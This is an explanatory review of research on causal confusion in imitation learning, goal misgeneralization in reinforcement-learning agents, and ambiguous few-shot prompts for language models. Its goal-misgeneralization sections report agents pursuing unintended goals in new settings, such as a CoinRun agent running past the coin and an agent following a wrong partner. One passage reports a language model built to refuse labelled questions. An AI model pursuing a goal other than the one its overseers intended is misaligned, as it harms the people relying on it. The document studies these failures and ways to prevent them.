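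**GABRIL.** A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually looks at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use this as a clue to the cause. An eye tracker records where the demonstrator looks, and software turns the gaze points into a map $g$ for each image. The map includes fainter traces from shortly before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what will soon matter. Training then minimizes

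$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{gaze}},$$

where $L_{\text{gaze}}$ is the average squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the policy's image encoder is most active. The policy doesn't need the eye tracker once training is over.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. As in the 2019 experiments, one version of each game displayed the player's previous action. GABRIL scored 13.0 per cent higher than plain cloning on average in the ordinary games and 27.1 per cent higher in the games with the cue. In the driving tests, it improved on cloning by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

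The larger gain in the games with the cue suggests that gaze helps with causal confusion, but it removed only part of the harm the cue caused. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL scored lower with the cue on screen than plain cloning did without the cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also acknowledge that experts sometimes look at distractions. GABRIL isn't designed for imitators that go wrong by copying past actions from a history of observations, and a gaze map can mark which part of an image matters but not which moment.

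In an experiment reported first in *CUPID* (2025) and again in Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull was enough. If another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically so that the upper book didn't fall. The experiment used 120 demonstrations.

| | White background | Dark background |
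|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The two pulls were equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations against a white background showed the horizontal pull. In tests against white, the policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally when a book was on top, and the upper book fell.

CUPID is a method for finding the demonstrations responsible for such failures. It runs the trained policy 25 times, then estimates how giving each demonstration more or less weight in training would change the success rate. Here it removed half the demonstrations, which reduced the excess of horizontal pulls against white. A policy trained on the rest succeeded in 21 of 25 trials.

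Another method compared successful and failed runs, and it appeared to attribute the failures to the book stacked on top. That book was present when the robot failed, but it was also the correct reason to pull vertically. Removing demonstrations with a stacked book would have worsened the bias towards horizontal pulls.

Rebalancing worked because 20 demonstrations showed a stacked book against white. Without them, the two cues would have been inseparable, like "cup" and "red" in the kitchen where every cup is red. A written instruction doesn't remove the problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report robots that did the task associated with the camera angle instead of the one they had been told to do.

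An imitator can fail even with the right mask over its inputs if it can't observe the real cause. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert can sense which way its body is facing. The imitator has only a compass, and a hidden wind affects both the compass and the robot's movement. The compass readings accompany the expert's turns in the demonstrations but become misleading when the wind changes.

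Ordinary imitation methods almost never reached the goal. The two new methods ignored the compass and used position, speed and joint angles. Across all the tasks tested, they averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate. They ignored the compass because of a diagram of causes and effects that Tagor and colleagues supplied, so the approach depends on someone knowing that diagram.

### Misread causes and unknown purposes

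In causal confusion, the demonstrator's action has a definite cause, but the learner attributes it to something else. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, for example, the learner might treat the brake light as the cause. Switching the light on and off would show that it has no effect on the driver's braking. Task ambiguity, by contrast, can remain even when every cause of the demonstrator's actions is known.

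Suppose a taxi driver stops for a person at the kerb. The right mask keeps the person and hides the brake light, but it doesn't show whether the driver stopped to let the person cross or to pick them up. Both policies respond to the same person, so they can have the same mask and differ only in what the car does next. At the sink, "anywhere to the left" and "at that exact distance to the left" both depend on where the cup and the sink are, so a mask over those positions can't distinguish them either.

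The driver's purpose also causes the braking, but it isn't in the camera image and may be the same in every recording, so a mask over the image has no entry for it.

It can be hard to tell from a robot's mistakes which of the two problems caused them. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained ACT on 100 simulated demonstrations of putting an object into a container, with no other objects or containers in view. It succeeded in 99.7 per cent of trials in such scenes. When they added three objects of the target's colour, it picked up the right object in only 39.2 per cent of trials. It lifted the object after 93.8 per cent of correct picks and placed it after 95.5 per cent of correct lifts. The robot could still lift and place objects, but it often chose the wrong one.

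Chavan and colleagues describe this as a failure to select the relevant object. It can also be a case of task ambiguity, because the demonstrations never showed a choice between two objects of the same colour. "Move the object of this colour" fitted the demonstrations as well as "move the object of this shape". A script produced the movements, so the robot could not have misread a person's reasons.

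Policies succeeded more often when they had more information about which object was intended. With a mixture of look-alike objects and containers, ACT succeeded in 14.0 per cent of trials. Pasting look-alikes into the training images raised this to 64.0 per cent, since the images now showed which objects the arm had passed over. A version that also received cropped pictures of the target and its container, and learned when to attend to each, reached 88.5 per cent. In a separate test with cups, the picture acted as a specification of the target: when the policy was given a picture of the wrong cup, the rate at which it chose that cup rose from at most 1 per cent to between 35 and 91 per cent.

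The remedies therefore differ in which problem they can solve.

| Remedy | Misread cause | Unknown purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the expert about chosen situations | Helps if the cue and the real cause call for different actions there | Helps if the possible purposes call for different actions there |
| Trial runs with a reward | Helps if following the cue lowers the reward | Helps only if the reward reflects the purpose |
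| Gaze | Helps if the cue and the cause are in different places | Rarely helps |
| Rebalanced data | Helps if some demonstrations separate the cue from the cause | Helps if some demonstrations separate the purposes |

Expert queries can address both problems, but each needs different questions. De Haan and colleagues' software asks about situations where the masks disagree. It would not ask whether the taxi should unlock its doors, since the two purposes share a mask. Gaze is even weaker evidence of purpose, because someone looking at a red cup is looking at both its colour and its shape.

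Another experiment in *CUPID* shows how a reward can resolve ambiguity about a task's purpose without anyone having to ask. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin, and in 40 it picked the bin up and moved it first. The trained policy always slid the bin, and it failed every time after the experimenters changed the weight distribution inside it. After CUPID selected the demonstrations, the robot picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

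The demonstrators had slid the bin themselves, so sliding it was not a case of causal confusion. The demonstrations didn't show whether they cared how the bin got under the shelf, and the measure of success counted only whether it ended up there. If they had wanted the bin to stay on the floor, perhaps because it was full, the same procedure would have selected the wrong behaviour. An agent trained by reward from the start can go wrong in a similar way.

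## Goal misgeneralization: agents that learn a different goal from the one rewarded

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward for some of the results, and adjusts its policy to make the rewarded actions more probable. Although the agent doesn't have to work out why a person did something, as it would with a demonstration, a reward can also fit more than one task, as with the red cup that was the only loose object in the training kitchen. In a game, the training levels are the agent's examples. If every level has a coin at its right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

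Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward is correct, but the agent scores poorly on it once the situation changes. With a badly written reward, by contrast, the agent scores well by doing something its designer didn't want. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of skill. An agent that gets stuck in an unfamiliar level earns nothing, while one that still plays well but heads for the wrong place can do more harm.

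### Four games

The best-known cases come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels, using 100,000 levels of each game. For the test, they changed one thing that had been the same in every training level.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent kept |
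|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Moving right |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Going to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Goal always a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Colour |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collecting keys |

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. It trained on 100,000 levels with enough variety in terrain to teach it to play, but the coin was always at the end. When the coin was instead placed somewhere in the middle, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

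"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous. Each level ended at a wall, so the agent could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Training had also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest at the wall and did not change when a coin was visible. The two networks had learned different wrong features from the same rewards.

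Keys and Chests is a less clear-cut case, because its two goals never earned the same reward. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. While keys are scarce, an agent loses nothing by collecting every key it sees. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn because keys gave the agent more frequent feedback than chests.

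A language model can show a similar tendency to collect keys without any training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes after a prompt explained what keys and doors do. In mazes with a key but no door, the model picked up the key 17 per cent of the time. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67.3 per cent of the time.

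### Colour, shape and the colour channel

In the maze with the line, the yellow line could be anywhere, so the agent could not rely on position. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials (leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to it). Whether this was an error depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training levels are consistent with both.

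*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines why agents followed colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half of the time and gems only about a fifth. So they built a smaller maze in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. A training run there took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

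When choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the gem, but many preferred the line when it was green. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training levels.

This happens because a computer stores each picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but can barely detect a red line, so it goes for the gem and appears to choose by colour. If the line is green, the agent detects both objects equally well and may go for the line, which makes it appear to choose by shape.

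To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered the agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Agents that preferred green to red more strongly also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line more strongly ($R^2$ = 0.56), so the channel explains a good part, but not all, of the "colour preference".

A person listing what a yellow line might stand for would think of "yellow things" and "lines", but probably not "whatever is bright in the green channel", because people don't see the green part of yellow separately. A learner may therefore be choosing between candidates that aren't on the person's list. The choice can also change with the random seed, so testing one agent doesn't establish what the next one from the same training will do. In a batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one competent agent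 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### A misled follower and a needless question

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned from a demonstrator in a way nobody intended. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. During training, the demonstrator, which knew the order, was often present. The agent could explore on its own, but following the demonstrator was quicker. It learned to follow, and to remember the order if the demonstrator disappeared partway through.

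In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and lost points each time, scoring far below an agent that moved at random. Its input included its latest reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But in training the partner had always been right, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" had fitted equally well, and the agent had no chance to learn when to stop following. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

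In many of the published cases, researchers set out to produce the failure, but this one came from an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose. That team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would have to learn whom to follow.

The same failure can occur without a reward or any change to the network's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples. In each, a person asked for the value of an expression such as $j + o - 6$, and the computer asked for $j$, then for $o$, and then gave the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns.

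Gopher was prompted with ten examples of asking about the unknowns in an expression before evaluating it, then tested on new expressions with zero to three unknowns. When there were one or three, it asked the right number of questions. When there were none, it tended to ask a question anyway, such as "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2. Both "ask about each unknown, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit the ten examples. These rules lead to the same behaviour whenever an expression has an unknown, so only expressions without unknowns can show which rule Gopher learned.

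The prompt also included a written description of the task, in which expressions could have "zero or more unknown variables" and the computer gives the value once all variables are known. The ten consistent examples influenced Gopher's behavior more than this description did.

### How much variation is enough

The obvious remedy is to vary whatever stayed constant in training, and in CoinRun a little variation was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, the agent collected coins anywhere in the level, even where it had never encountered one.

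The agent in the cheese maze needed much more variation in where the cheese appeared during training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised them because by then the corner was no longer a reliable guide even in training.

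Another of Shah and colleagues' games shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training includes evidence against that goal. The agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned no points. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields made sense. When episodes lasted 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though only apples had been rewarded. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

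A designer can also ask a person which goal is intended. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that Aligned AI researchers tested the company's own method on the game of that name. The software collected pictures, without any reward, from 50 levels with coins in new places and compared them with the training levels. It then proposed two candidate goals and showed a person a picture of success for each. After the person picked one, further training on that goal raised the share of coins collected from 59.13 to 71.70 per cent. An agent that pursued both goals without the person's answer collected 65.42 per cent. The method is proprietary, and it needed access to levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

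### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Developers can't deliberately add levels that would expose a wrong goal if they don't know which wrong goal an agent might learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, search for such levels.

Ordinary training optimizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the coin is worth one point and is at the right-hand end in 990 of 1,000 levels. A policy that always runs to the right-hand end and misses the coin in the other ten levels averages 0.99. The best possible average is 1, so training may well stop at this policy because it is within 0.01 of that. If the coin is elsewhere in nine out of ten levels after training, the same policy averages 0.1.

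Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be perfect for the wrong goal there and still fall more than $C$ short of the best possible true reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a fraction $\beta$ of those after training. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average true reward in training, but afterwards is perfect for the wrong goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average true reward. The training bound holds because a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

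Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy gets there:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta),$$

where $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The adversary keeps choosing the levels where the current policy's regret is greatest. A policy that always runs to the end has no regret in the 990 levels and a regret of one in the other ten, so the adversary would train it on those ten.

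Under this objective, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum also stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best true reward in every mix of levels. The policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret in any level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore in any mix of them.

The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In two of them, cheese in a corner and a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could learn to go to the dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on those. In the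 corner game, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese at a share of 1 per cent.

The most flexible method, which also makes altered copies of levels, worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero when it was given the exact regret. Calculating exact regret requires another program that can already solve every level. When the method had to estimate the best possible reward from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely got high scores in distinguishing levels by chance. With no distinguishing levels in training, the adversary could succeed only if its alterations could create some.

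The adversary in effect searches for tests that disambiguate the goal, but it can't supply the answers. The proof assumes that the reward is correct in every level the adversary chooses. That is easy to arrange when the goal is to reach a coin. But if a person has never decided whether a yellow gem would do instead of a yellow line, there is no correct reward yet for a level that tests the difference.

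### Predicting which goal an agent will keep

Neither theorem predicts which of two goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from an agent's training history. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, and 96 more trained on one and then another. Each agent then faced each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times. The objects included colours and shapes the agent had not trained on.

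The agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to be. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairings to give every object a score for each agent. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of pairings.

Shape usually counted for more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The strength of each feature varied, however. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Brown and Young summarize these differences in a table $M$ that records how far training on one feature raises the value of another. If $\phi$ lists the features of the training goal and $\phi'$ those of a new object, then after training from a neutral start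 the new object has this share of the goal's value:

$$\frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi}{\phi^{\top} M \phi}.$$

According to the fitted numbers, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63 per cent of the goal's value and a red ring has 25 per cent. After training on a red diamond, the figures are 42 per cent for a blue diamond and 47 per cent for a red ring. The table describes this network's inductive bias numerically.

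Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. One trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more but hardly learned to value crosses, because red was already enough to find the goal. A model of how these values build up predicted the agents' choices with an average error (KL divergence) of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely and 0.204 for a version that considered only the last goal. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153.

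These figures come from one kind of network and one kind of maze, and each agent had a single random seed. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, that is a reason not to conclude much from any individual agent.

Earlier training can matter in language models too. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model two policies, which it followed about equally often. Under one, it answered questions labeled A and refused questions labeled B. Under the other, it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. They built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

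### A goal or only a habit?

One objection is that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right that an observer describes as wanting to reach the end. The objection is a good one for CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues compared their standard agent with a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The script collected 55.50 per cent of the coins and the trained agent 59.13 per cent. The permeable wall also supports the objection, since an agent trying to reach the end of the level could have stopped there.

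The agent's behavior in the mazes is harder to explain as a habit of movement. Every maze has a different layout, and getting to the top right corner can mean going left or down first, so no fixed sequence of moves would work in all of them. Going to the corner by whatever route is open could still be called a habit, but it adapts to obstacles, which is much of what people mean by a goal.

Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for the difference. It compares how probable a path $\tau$ is on two assumptions. An "agent" acts to maximize some reward $R$, and a "device" follows some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what is in front of it:

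$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where each $\eta$ is a prior. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward and its paths are more probable for an agent than for a device. (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't define what counts as low.) On a 20-by-20 grid, direct paths to the wrong square were about 8 million times as probable for an agent as for a device. Mostly aimless paths were somewhat more probable for a device.

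This supports the distinction between misdirected skill and lost skill, but it doesn't refute the objection. A script generated the paths, so the test didn't involve a trained network. The devices could sense only the type of square directly in front of them, whereas the agents' possible rewards included one for every square on the grid. The test's design therefore guarantees that a habit of walking to one particular square from anywhere counts as a goal.

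*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked inside the network of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. Parts of the network tracked the cheese's position even though the agent often went to the corner instead, so the agent had not simply failed to detect the cheese. The study describes the network as pursuing several goals, and in some mazes the corner goal prevailed. But a network can represent the cheese's position without aiming for the cheese.

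Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test of either kind can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or any food, and an observer has to choose how specifically to describe the goal before measuring anything. Like the agent in training, the observer has a limited number of examples that fit many goals. More tests can rule out some of these goals, as the permeable wall ruled out "go to the wall".

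Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour: an agent has a goal in a setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants to pursue it. This is enough to predict that the follower will go wrong with a bad partner, but not what it would do if someone blocked its path to the partner. Blocking the path would be a useful test, because an agent with the goal of staying close would look for a way round, while one with a simpler habit might stop.

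## Text prompts whose examples fit two rules

Sixteen short texts are enough to make two rules coincide in a language model's prompt, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in the same place to make two goals coincide. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote few-shot prompts in which eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0. The reviews were in random order, with no instruction. The label 1 could mean "positive" or "about a film", and both rules fit all 16 examples.

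### Measuring which rule a model uses

The test reviews were positive reviews of restaurants and negative reviews of films, on which the two rules always disagree. For any rule $h$, the $h$-accuracy is the share of these reviews on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches the rule's answer $h(x)$:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

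The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the two answers match and zero if they don't. Here is an invented test set of six reviews.

| Test review | "Positive" rule | "Film" rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best tacos in town | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kind staff and fresh bread | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A dull plot and wooden acting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I walked out of the cinema | 0 | 1 | 0 |
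| The sequel is even worse | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model's answers fit the "positive" rule on four reviews and the "film" rule on two, so its accuracy is 0.67 for sentiment and 0.33 for topic. The two figures always add up to one because every answer fits exactly one of the rules.

A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a model could get it by following each rule half of the time, by guessing, or by answering 1 to everything. Si and colleagues corrected for any general bias towards one label, which removes part of this problem.

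### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues tested davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, a version also trained to carry out written requests (instruction tuning). The texts were reviews, online comments, pairs of sentences, and questions about a passage. For each kind, they paired the feature that the dataset's labels record with a series of alternatives, such as text length or the use of capitals. Each result is an average over three sets of 16 examples and 1,200 test items. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models followed the dataset's own feature.

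| Texts | Dataset's own feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Positive or negative | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Sentence pairs | Whether the first implies the second | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Questions on a passage | Whether the answer is yes | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | 45.8 | 45.9 |

Both models sorted by sentiment much more often than by length, capitals or final punctuation. On sentence pairs and questions, davinci tended to sort by the alternative feature, while text-davinci-002 sorted by meaning. Davinci's results may reflect ability as much as preference, since a model that can't tell whether one sentence implies another can't sort by it. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, and the two models also differed in their original training data.

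Neither model showed a clear preference on the comments. This is mildly reassuring, because the alternatives included the gender, race and religion of the people mentioned, but Si and colleagues warn against assuming the same holds in other settings.

### Instructions, labels, explanations and extra examples

A preference for sentiment helps a person who wants sentiment and gets in the way of one who wants to pick out film reviews. Si and colleagues therefore tried four ways of steering the models towards the alternative feature:

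- an instruction before the examples, such as a request to say whether a review comes from a film site or a restaurant site;
- meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" in place of 1 and 0;
- a stock explanation in every example, such as a sentence pointing out that the review ends with an exclamation mark;
- disambiguating examples, which replaced eight of the 16 and fitted only the intended rule.

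The table gives the average accuracy for the intended feature in per cent, with the change in points in brackets.

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| With an instruction | 44.5 (−2.4) | 54.7 (+24.2) |
| With meaningful labels | 62.5 (+15.6) | 54.9 (+24.4) |
| With explanations | 61.2 (+14.3) | 64.3 (+33.8) |
| With disambiguating examples | 65.5 (+18.6) | 51.6 (+21.1) |

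An instruction barely helped the untuned model, which performed best with better examples. All three remedies that used words helped text-davinci-002 more than better examples did.

This is odd, because the disambiguating examples settle which rule is meant. Eight of them contradict the default rule, so a model that keeps using it gets half of the prompt's own examples wrong. The remaining errors come from a failure to use this evidence. Si and colleagues think that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a familiar task, without learning the link between input and label from the examples. If so, a word such as "long" may help a model recognize the right task more than eight more examples would.

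They conclude that the remedies were less effective against strong preferences, but the figures for individual features are more mixed. These figures are for text-davinci-002 on reviews, where the model initially followed sentiment more than 90% of the time.

| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples only | Instruction | Labels | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
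| Length | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 38.3 | 12.8 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | about 15 | 3.4 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Models strongly preferred sentiment to topic, but three of the four remedies reversed that preference almost completely. Scores for final punctuation hardly changed except with explanations, and even then reached only 49.5 per cent, about what a model would score by guessing. The kind of feature seems to matter as much as the strength of the preference. Topic is part of a review's meaning, and Si and colleagues suspect that models have trouble even recognizing some features that, like final punctuation, are not.

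The wording of a remedy matters too. The labels for final punctuation were "period" and "other", and "other" gives little indication that the answer depends on an exclamation mark.

### People on the same kind of test

Tamkin and colleagues had compared people with models a little earlier on AmbiBench, their 2022 benchmark of simple sentences with two features each. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and either could determine whether the sentence is labeled X or Y. The other sentences pair a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, or a proper noun with a negation.

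In one experiment, people and models saw an instruction and two labelled sentences that differed in both features, then labelled a third. The instruction either named the feature that determined the labels or had the name blanked out. With the name blanked out, nobody could know the answer, and people and many of the models scored about 50 per cent. However, every person answered correctly when the hidden feature was negation.

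Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have an inductive bias that makes "not" stand out. The result rests on about eight or nine people, since the 51 who took this version were split across six hidden features. Such a bias also helps only when it matches the task, so someone who always sorts by negation will be wrong whenever the proper noun decides the answer. A tester can allow for this by making each candidate rule the right one equally often. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) does so with sets of three numbers that each fit four rules. Each set starts four trials, each with a different rule as the target, so always choosing the same rule gives the right answer in only one of them.

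When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did nearly as well. All the other models, including the untuned davinci and the smaller tuned ones, did relatively poorly. This agrees with what Si and colleagues found about instructions.

### Up to twenty examples

In another experiment, the feature's name was left blank, so people and models had only examples to go on. They labelled 20 sentences one at a time and were told the right label after each. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples single out one feature and makes no mistakes afterwards.

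It's easy to work out how fast that can happen. Both features vary at random, so each sentence after the opening one has an even chance of separating them. After $n$ sentences, the chance that both features still fit is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

After five sentences this is one in 16, and the oracle labels the sixth correctly about 97 per cent of the time.

No person or model learned that quickly. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants, who did about as well as two untuned models. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling this superhuman, since people may have been tired or distracted. The oracle also has an advantage they don't discuss, because it considers only two features, while a person has to notice that a rabbi, an imam and a bishop have something in common before considering it as a possible rule.

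A model that had worked out the rule often couldn't state it. After the 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models what the blanked-out category was. The models sometimes named it correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other features. Asking them was therefore a poor substitute for testing them on examples where the two rules give different answers.

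Tamkin and colleagues improved the untuned davinci by fine-tuning it on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. Both features varied in these prompts, and the model had to identify the one that mattered. On the other two tasks, it then matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to outperform it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on control prompts, which had the same format and kinds of sentence but varied only one feature, brought no improvement, so the benefit evidently came from practice at choosing between two readings.

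They also tried a more practical case, in which text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create online storage for a company's staff. The two examples in the prompt happened to be for people with Japanese names, and both put the storage on a server in Japan. For a new colleague called Margaret Richards, the model sometimes kept the Japanese server and sometimes chose another. It switched far more often for white American names than for Greek or Indian ones. After one more example that paired a non-Japanese name with the Japanese server, the model nearly always kept that server for other names of the same origin. An employee could easily overlook the wrong server in a long command.

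### Which examples still mislead newer models

GPT-3 is now an old model, and most recent experiments study related questions without repeating these tests. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) comes closest. It tested two models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on inferring a relation from two, four or eight pairs, such as a company and the person associated with it. Some pairs identified the relation and others left it ambiguous. (If a company's founder also runs it, the pair fits both "founder" and "chief executive".) Accuracy was higher with the identifying pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of pairs. Larger models evidently still need examples that rule out the other possible relations.

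Examples can also keep a model using the right feature when it would otherwise reason its way to a worse one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Without examples, longer reasoning shifted some models' predictions from study hours, which did predict grades, to less relevant facts. With examples, the predictions stayed strongly linked to study hours. The models seem to have found the most similar students in the prompt and used their grades as a guide, which doesn't require inferring a rule.

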